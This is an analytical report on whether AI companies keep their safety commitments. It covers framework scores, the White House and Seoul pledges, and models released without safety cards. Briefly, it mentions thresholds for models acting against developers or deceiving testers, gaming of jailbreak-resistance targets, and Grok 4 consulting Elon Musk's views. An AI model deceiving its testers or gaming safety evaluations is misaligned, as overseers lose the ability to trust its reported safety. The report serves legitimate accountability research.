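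Outside pressure got companies to adopt policies more reliably than it got them to carry them out. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999) studied ethics programmes at large American companies and found that outside pressure was associated with the parts that are easy to keep separate from daily work, such as a written code. Commitment from top managers was associated both with those parts and with the parts that affect how a company runs, such as judging employees on their conduct. Much of the evidence came from the companies' own survey answers, which may be too favourable. Still, the finding fits with the buyback study, in which companies with more shares held by pension funds, banks and other institutions tended to carry out less of their plans, although that link weakened in the fullest version of the model.

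None of these researchers tested whether putting one named person in charge of a promise helps a company keep it. Business advisers often recommend doing so, and Tonello wants every public climate goal to have an owner and a source of funds. This is sensible, but an owner whom the chief executive can overrule may not change much.

### Targets that disappeared

An emissions target is a more exact promise than a buyback plan because it has an amount, a starting point and a final year. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked the outcomes for 1,041 companies around the world whose targets ended in 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of its emissions from bought electricity.

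Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) failed. The other 320 (31%) had not disclosed an outcome by 2021, and Jiang and colleagues class their targets as having disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes one of these companies, the Finnish airline Finnair. Finnair's financial statements for 2020 did not mention the old target and gave two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

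Some of the disappearances were probably innocent. Jiang and colleagues think some companies quietly dropped a target they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. On average, the companies in this group cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% came in 2020. Where a vanished target was for an absolute amount of emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from other disclosures, and 63% of those companies would have missed. If the same share held for all 320 companies in the group, about 28% of the whole sample missed their targets, three times the share recorded as failures.

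Companies that missed their targets drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The press covered three failures, all of which the companies had already admitted. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, although announcing a target had improved media sentiment and ratings.

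Kraft Heinz and FedEx, two of the companies whose missed targets made the news, did seem to suffer. Their shares fell by about 6% and 4%, relative to what the market's movements would predict, around the time of the articles, and shareholders put environmental proposals to both the next year. Two companies are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues infer from them that outsiders may end up punishing companies that admit missing their targets and sparing those that say nothing.

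The 61% of companies that met their targets kept a public, dated, numerical promise although nobody would have punished them for missing it. Some may have set targets they were already on course to meet. Jiang and colleagues found no link between a target's ambition and failure, which counts against the idea that companies fail mainly because they promise too much. But companies in materials and energy, where cutting emissions is expensive, met their targets least often, while those in health care and finance did best, so a target that looks modest can still be hard for a steelmaker to meet.

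More recent American figures also suggest that companies make the most progress where progress is easiest. Tonello reports that 58% of S&P 500 companies with targets for emissions from their own operations had flat or rising emissions between 2021 and 2025. The share was 40% for emissions from bought electricity. Many of the targets run to 2030, so these companies have not necessarily missed them. 55% of sustainability executives said cost or competition for capital might make their company adjust or delay a target, more than chose any other reason.

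Electricity targets are easier to meet partly because a company can buy contracts and certificates for renewable power and count them against its emissions. The typical S&P 500 company reduced its electricity emissions by 59% between 2021 and 2025 if these purchases are counted, and by 39% if emissions are calculated from the local grid's mix of power. Nvidia and T-Mobile reported zero emissions by the first method in 2025 and substantial emissions by the second. An exact target makes a promise easier to check, but it also encourages a company to look for the cheapest way to meet it.

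### Who has to agree to a change?

Surprisingly, companies' emissions targets disappeared more often in countries that required them to disclose environmental information (34%, compared with 22% elsewhere). Targets also disappeared more often in countries that put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it, though they allow that companies in the other countries may report their successes less reliably. If pressure does lead companies to drop targets, then harsher consequences for breaking a commitment will also lead companies to delete more of them, unless deletion has consequences too.

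A bank loan agreement typically contains promises about how the borrower will behave, such as keeping its debts below a certain level. *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts* (Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi, 2009) examined a large sample of agreements between banks and American listed companies. The parties renegotiated more than 90% of the long-term loans before they were due to end, often fairly early and with substantial changes to the loan's amount, length or price. They usually did so because they had learned something new about the borrower or the economy, and rarely because the borrower was in financial distress.

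Loan agreements are usually amended, but they keep their force because the borrower can't loosen the terms alone. The bank has to agree, and it can refuse or ask for something in return, such as a higher interest rate. Who must consent to changes is therefore a better guide to a promise's strength than how often it changes. An AI company can amend its safety framework without anyone else's consent.

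Bank lending is only a partial comparison, because a bank has its own money at stake, employs people to read the borrower's accounts, and can put a price on every clause it gives up. The public has none of these advantages, and nobody has shown that a board, trustee or regulator would bargain as hard on its behalf.

### Eight features and what they predict

These studies suggest eight features that might help a written commitment last. Each can be stated as a prediction and tested against a company's record, in AI or elsewhere.

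| Feature | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Companies more often carry out a promise that states a measurable result | Suggestive. Responsible Care set no levels and its members did no better than others, but it also lacked inspectors and penalties |
| A date | Companies more often carry out a promise that falls due on a stated day | Conjecture. Buybacks had no date and emissions targets did, but the two differ in many other ways |
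| Achievability | Companies more often carry out a promise when they know how to keep it at a cost they planned for | Mixed. High-emitting industries met fewer targets, but ambitious targets did not fail more often |
| A named owner with resources | Companies more often carry out a promise when one person answers for it and controls the staff and money it needs | Mostly conjecture. Managers' commitment and firms' capabilities seem to matter, but nobody tested named owners |
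| Outside verification | Companies more often carry out a promise when an independent party keeps checking the promised conduct | The strongest of the eight. Inspection by regulators and monitoring by customers both went with better follow-through |
| A penalty | Companies more often carry out a promise when breaking it costs them something | Moderate. Firms complied more when they expected customers to punish them, but threats at the outset went with weaker follow-through |
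| A costly amendment process | Companies less often delete a promise before it falls due when someone else must agree | Conjecture, by analogy with loans |
| Compatibility with what rivals do | Companies more often carry out a promise when keeping it does not put them behind their competitors | Suggestive. Plants followed through more when regulators also watched their competitors |

The evidence for outside verification is strongest only relative to the other seven features. It consists of associations, and the most closely watched plants and firms may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. The case for including a board that can overrule the chief executive is about as good as the case for most of these features. Two studies of different policies support it, though the buyback study found only a small effect.

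The predictions can also conflict. A company that wants an achievable promise will be tempted to write a vague one, and a strict amendment process will preserve bad promises along with good ones. The nuclear industry, the best case of self-regulation here, had outside checks, a regulator that could punish companies, and weak competition, all at the same time. Perhaps no single feature does much without the others.

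### How far the comparison with AI holds

The chemical companies' motives were probably the closest to those of AI companies. They wanted to protect a shared reputation, and a serious accident with one company's AI model could likewise damage its rivals. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a shared reputation tempts each company to leave the effort to others, because a failure often harms the whole industry. King and Lenox add that a trade association in such an industry can help its members by influencing public perceptions instead of addressing the problem.

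AI safety is harder to measure. King and Lenox had a decade of legally required emissions reports from thousands of plants, and they thought a study like theirs would be nearly impossible in many other industries. Nobody publishes a comparable inventory of what AI models can do or how well their safeguards work. Only about a dozen companies have safety frameworks, which is too few for the statistical methods these studies used. A small group should in theory find it easier to cooperate, as the nuclear companies did, but those companies were not competing to release better products every few months, as AI companies are.

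An emissions target can stay unchanged for ten years because boilers change little in that time. AI develops so quickly that a company may learn within a year that its test measures the wrong thing. It will therefore have more good reasons than a manufacturer to rewrite its commitments, but also more opportunities to rewrite them for bad reasons.

The largest difference is in how much keeping the promise disrupts a company's business. A company can keep operating while it buys back shares or fits a cleaner boiler. None of the studies followed companies that had made anything like a pause commitment. The nearest case is the nuclear plant that shut down after its own industry body had reported on it, but the government ordered that shutdown.

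## How precisely do the frameworks bind the companies?

People outside a company can't tell whether it kept a promise unless the promise is worded exactly, though exact wording may or may not make the company keep it. To find out what companies had committed to, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

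The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. They cover how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet; how it decides how much risk is too much; which safeguards it promises and how it checks them; and who decides, advises and audits. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it covers in an exemplary way. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

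| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Setting limits | Finding risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
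| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. Many of the best provisions come from outside the leading labs. G42, an Emirati company, earned 90% for promising annual outside audits of its compliance, and Naver earned 90% for committing to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold.

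Companies scored lowest where a framework would have to give a number. None scored above 10% for stating how well its safeguards against misuse must perform, for example that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks may succeed. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantifying a capability threshold. Companies were much clearer about procedure, with ten scoring at least 50% for setting out who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis. However, none scored above 50% for committing to halt development if safeguards fall short.

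### How much weight the scores can bear

Stelling and colleagues marked only what the companies wrote, and they checked whether a provision was present without judging its quality. A company could therefore earn marks for a threshold set so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it. Detail also earned marks. Amazon got the top mark for protecting its models against theft (74%) with nearly three pages on its security systems, including the encryption standards it uses.

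Careful readers can also disagree about what a sentence commits a company to. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues considered this heavily hedged but still gave it 50%, the same score they gave OpenAI for promising outright to halt development at its Critical level. A stricter reader would say that xAI committed to nothing, because it wrote only that it "may" shut the system down.

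The 54% figure probably overstates how much the companies could gain by copying each other, because taking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion tends to select the marks where the scorers were most generous. Some gap would appear even if all twelve frameworks were equally good. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, a fact disclosed in the study. The typical score of 18% is low even allowing for these problems, but they are a reason not to read much into the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

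The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic scored highest with version 2.2 of its policy, but replaced that version in February 2026, after the scoring had closed.

### Required, requested or merely allowed

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined a single framework more closely in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used a method from affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy or hard for people to do. They treated OpenAI's document as a tool with three users: the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They classified each passage by whether it demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action by each user. Demands and refusals are the strongest because the user can't work around them.

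One analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it makes requests but no demands. In that reading, the framework requests tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and requests that the board committee oversee the chief executive's decisions. It allows the chief executive to skip the tests and reject the advisory group's recommendations. The only action the analysis lists as ruled out is the advisory group blocking the chief executive.

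Part of this result follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but no company's written policy could pass that test. OpenAI does write that systems with High capability "must have" adequate safeguards before release. No one outside the company can enforce that "must", and better wording would not change that.

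The claim that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities is also overstated. OpenAI deleted the terms "low" and "medium" in 2025, saying that those levels had played no part in how it carried out the work. But the 2023 version already allowed OpenAI to release any model that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, so deleting the terms didn't allow any additional releases.

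The analysis is more useful on who holds power. The chief executive (or a delegate) chooses the advisory group's members, may act without them, and decides how much money and staff the testing gets. Each of these arrangements is common in companies, but together they make the strength of the process depend heavily on one person's willingness to use it.

### Wording that leaves room

Some thresholds have no defined measure. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous level of automated AI research as "substantially accelerating" progress, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the company's third framework, which compares progress only with "historical rates". Meta's strictest threshold applies to a model that "would uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so somebody has to judge whether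 an attacker could have carried out the scenario with other tools. Safeguards must then reduce the risk to "moderate levels", which Meta does not define.

OpenAI's central promise is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this says almost nothing, because sufficiently minimising a risk is by definition enough, whatever the level of danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the same revision sets "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means. Both are partly right. OpenAI now requires staff to set a minimum performance for each safeguard, but they set it afresh for each release, and OpenAI warns that its examples of safeguards are not a "definitive checklist". Outsiders therefore know what kind of argument OpenAI will make, but not how strong it has to be.

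Changing a verb can also weaken a commitment. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. By August, Stelling and colleagues found, xAI had dropped the commitment to outside testing and changed the other to "we may notify". Google DeepMind similarly used to say that it would update a released model's safety case through further attacks on the model and new threat analysis. It now says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

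Executives usually make the final decision. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" of whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose. An advisory panel with a veto could also be wrong, but outsiders might never learn that an executive had overruled the panel. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of its advisory group's recommendations, but its promise to share its reasoning for a release with the public does not mention the group's advice.

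Companies also write their own amendments, and they sometimes announce them in advance. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical, the level with the strictest requirements. It will also update its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with AI safety laws, as its processes change. Anthropic's version 3.0 lets it publish a change on the day the change takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. However, in April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, and The Next Web reports that outside organisations are to take part in OpenAI's current rewrite of its framework.

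Finally, a company can promise safeguards that it has not yet chosen. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models whose reasoning reaches its highest level of concern for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's commitment to pause on Critical models "until we have specified" their safeguards is much stronger, but OpenAI writes the missing standard itself and can end the pause by writing an easy one. The missing standard became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model rated Critical.

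### What an outsider could check

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has a precise clause and a vague one about the same document, its Risk Report. (Anthropic amended the policy several times between February and July 2026 but kept its main sections.)

In the precise clause, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months". It published the first in February 2026, so the next was due by the end of August. Each report must cover every model that is publicly available at the time, which an outsider can check against the list of models on sale. Anthropic also lists what each report must contain, including test results, safeguards and an overall assessment of risk, and a reader can check that each is included. A reader with no technical training could do most of this in an afternoon, but it would not show whether the assessment was right.

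The vague clause covers changes between reports. If Anthropic makes a lasting change to the safeguards it has described, it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that the change does not "significantly increase the level of risk". Suppose it halved the number of staff who review suspicious conversations. An outsider could check whether the next report mentioned the cut, because Anthropic also promises to track and report noteworthy changes. To check whether Anthropic had followed the rest of the clause, the outsider would need to know how hard it had tried, how much risk there was before and after, and how large an increase counts as significant. More transparency would help establish the facts, but even with access to every file in the company, two honest experts could disagree because the clause doesn't define a strong attempt or a significant increase.

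Commitments with exact numbers can still be hard to check. Anthropic must publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model it uses only internally falls within the scope of the Risk Reports. But Anthropic makes that determination in private and could postpone it without missing the deadline. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Both thresholds are far more definite than "historical rates", but applying them requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without the model, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

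### The case for flexibility

Companies can reasonably argue that precise rules written early are often wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full assessment of its models after every three months of improvements. A year later it changed this to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough work. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help, one of its original triggers for stronger safeguards, did not justify them at the level it had first chosen. It stopped fixing its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests might miss new dangers and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. By 2026 it considered a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". These are the company's own explanations for changes that mostly made its work easier, but they are specific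 and plausible.

Precision can also lead companies to follow the letter of a rule but not its purpose, as Wijen argued about environmental standards. The frameworks do not promise, for example, that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks will succeed. If one did, the result would depend on which jailbreaks the company tried. A team under pressure could meet the target by testing old jailbreaks that every model now resists, which would improve the number without improving protection. A vaguer duty to show that determined attackers will fail would at least keep the team's attention on those attackers.

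An exact list of dangers also leaves some out. OpenAI closely tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore covers only the specific dangers it names. A danger that nobody can yet measure could be worse than those on the list. Most of the other companies share this weakness, since nine of the twelve scored zero for committing to look for unknown risks.

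Anthropic replaced lists of safeguards for future models with the idea that a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems are safe. It acknowledged a drawback of this flexibility, which is that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best remedy is for outsiders to judge the arguments. A flexible standard therefore makes independent judges more necessary, but the frameworks are mostly vague about their involvement too. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

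Stelling and colleagues suggest that flexible wording suits a framework meant to help a company learn to manage unfamiliar risks, but is much less suited to one that outsiders will use to hold the company to account. They think the current frameworks are closer to learning tools, though lawmakers increasingly treat them as accountability tools. California does this most directly, since it can fine a company for violating its own framework.

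The two purposes conflict less than this suggests, because the argument for flexibility applies to only some of the vagueness. Nobody yet knows how to measure the risk that a model will deceive its testers, so a company has good reason not to commit to a figure. But banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer and arrange an audit. The scores fit this distinction. By copying the best existing provisions, the median company could raise its governance score from 20% to 75%, but its score for setting risk limits only from 17% to 39%, because the methods for setting them may not exist yet.

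Explaining a change is even easier. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it published its reasons at length, so people could argue with them. Stelling and colleagues found no such explanation for the changes that made xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks less specific. Either company could have published a log of what changed and why without committing itself to a bad test.

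## What does the record across companies show?

AI companies have also made safety promises outside their frameworks, first at the White House in 2023 and then at the Seoul summit in 2024. Researchers, campaigners and journalists have tracked those promises more closely than the frameworks, so most of the dated cases in which a company kept or missed a commitment concern its promises to governments.

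### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, examines the evidence of what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage of the original text, and answered them from documents the companies had published. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

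The average company satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
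| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The figure for labelling is too high because many companies got full marks simply for not making models that produce sound or images. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result.

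The average score for model weights depends on Palantir, a data-analysis company that the study scores at 0% in one place and 100% in another. If Palantir scored 0%, the average is 17%. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point. Companies have a reason to disclose little about security, since a detailed description could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that each part of this commitment was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

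Companies were also selective in their public reports. All sixteen described what their models could do, which they would want customers to know anyway, but only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The study can hardly separate the effect of membership from that of signing early, because the six members were also six of the seven original signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. On one of the 30 questions, most of the companies that earned the point did so by being members. The members also include some of the richest companies in the industry, which can afford staff to document their work.

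All of these scores measure public disclosure, which may differ from conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its model weights very well but never mentioned it would have scored zero for it. A company could also earn points through disclosure that its conduct might not have earned. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

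Some companies also judged themselves more favorably than the researchers did. For example, Meta counted its public releases as sharing information about risks, while Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done, but they did not treat the page as proof that Anthropic had met those commitments.

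### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and a wider range of it. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

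| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The column on risk assessment comes closest to measuring conduct, because the experts graded the tests companies had run rather than the tests they had promised. They found that no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. They also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

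The institute's main finding about commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as their models approach dangerous levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and reviewers worried that if every company waits for the others to be careful, all of them will become less careful. The reviewers criticized companies for rewriting these promises, but did not accuse any of the four of continuing after reaching a point where it was required to pause.

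Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its graders share its concerns. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The index partly reflects these views. It scores companies on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and on whether they answered the institute's own survey. A company could lose marks on both indicators even if it carried out its safety framework exactly as written.

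Mistral, which came last, objected that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since Meta wrote one while it was releasing its own model weights.

Changes in the grades since the previous edition (Cumming 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*) also need some care. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. But the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. The index is best read as the informed opinion of a worried panel, and its comparisons between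 companies are probably more reliable than the grades themselves.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This promise was very easy for outsiders to check because it had a deadline and they could see whether each company had published a document.

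Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks technology companies' promises, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not fully met the commitment. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The ten included Meta, Mistral and xAI. Because xAI had published a draft, the count combines companies that had published nothing with companies whose documents the group found incomplete.

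A simpler test is whether a company published a framework. According to METR's list, ten of the sixteen had done so by December 2025, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing, ten months after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026. The institute notes that Z.ai largely defers to Chinese regulation, which may be an adequate reason for not wanting its own framework, but Z.ai had still promised to publish one.

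Anthropic and OpenAI had the easiest time because the main promise was to publish a safety framework, and both had done so before the summit.

xAI's case took longer. In February 2025 it published a draft and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported three days after that date that xAI had missed it, as The Midas Project had pointed out. xAI had a new version out by August. It was therefore about three months late, and it promised less than the draft had.

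### Models released without a safety report

When companies release an important model, they usually publish a model card or system card that describes what the model can do, how they tested it and what risks they found. In the White House commitments, companies promised such a report for every major release more powerful than the best models then available. The Seoul signatories similarly promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risk assessments. During 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without a card.

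Google opened **Gemini 2.5 Pro** to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, and advertised it as the leader on common benchmarks. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the model almost certainly fell within the White House commitments. A Google spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini said instead that there was no card because the release was "experimental".

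The card came out on 16 April, three weeks after the launch. By then Google was calling the model a preview. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the company publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June.

At Seoul, Google had also promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments, help assess its models' risks. The first card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers", without naming them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's reply that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI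 Security Institute, a government body, was among those that had checked Gemini 2.5. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, calls Google's silence about governments an explicit violation. Google had promised to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so saying nothing for five months did not meet that commitment. It later named the institute, so it kept the promise late and only in part.

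Whether the card was late depends on what counts as a release. Google treated "experimental" as a stage before release, although anyone could use the model. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which is how most people would read the promise. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested to Fortune that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until a full release. Google said it had tested the model in advance, which fits the second explanation better, but outsiders could not confirm that it had.

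**GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released this model to software developers on 14 April 2025, also without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. When it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it added that the model introduced no new modalities (such as sound or video) or ways of interacting with it (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

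Some test results were available by then. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreak attempts collected from people but only 0.23 on a harder academic test, below o3. These results measure how well the model resists misuse and don't show whether it had dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's argument is stronger than Google's. The White House commitment that OpenAI signed covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most powerful model. Researchers who objected were defending OpenAI's custom of publishing a card with its models more than a written promise. Their worry is still fair, because a company that decides which of its models are frontier models also decides when its promises apply. OpenAI had a clearer lapse earlier in the year, when it released Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, weeks before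 publishing the tool's card.

**Grok 4.** xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and did not publicly explain why. It did not answer when Nolan asked whether a card existed (*Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul commitments.

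Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. He works for a competitor, but such a report would normally answer those questions. Meanwhile, users had found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views before giving its own on political subjects. xAI acknowledged the problem, changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

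xAI has since improved. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company now states that it publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found large gaps in its testing, including no data on whether its models can automate AI research.

Google DeepMind has also made its cards easier to find by collecting them, with dates, on its *Model cards* page. For many models, however, the date is that of the latest update, so readers cannot tell from it whether the first card came out on time.

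Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and published the promised model card on time. Nolan describes the card as about as brief as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it gave researchers little to assess.

### How three frameworks changed

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each rewritten their frameworks since early 2025, and some of the changes strengthen the frameworks while others weaken them. Google DeepMind's framework now covers AI that manipulates people, AI that acts against its developers' intentions, and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. Meta's framework now describes threats in more detail and includes provisions on losing control of a model.

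Companies have weakened their commitments about what they will do if they find a danger. According to one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has retreated from its own. Reviewers also criticised Meta for narrowing the range of risks it considers, not disclosing its thresholds and giving its board no power over releases. They could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from the executives, could stop a release.

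Google DeepMind and Meta may well have learned more about the risks while becoming less willing to pause because of them. A company that only wanted to escape its obligations would have little reason to add new dangers to its list. Adding a danger mainly commits a company to more testing and analysis, whereas a promise to pause could mean losing a product.

xAI's changes are harder to assess. It updated its framework again on 30 December 2025 and, in the new version, xAI (2025) states that the document complies with California's law on frontier AI. It also plans to "continuously review and adjust" the text. Six months later, the institute's reviewers found that the framework named nobody with authority to make decisions and provided for no audit or oversight body. They also found no procedure that tied a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Unless xAI adds one, it will be difficult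 to say whether it has broken its most important promises, because the framework doesn't settle what has to happen when a test goes badly.

### What kinds of promise did companies keep?

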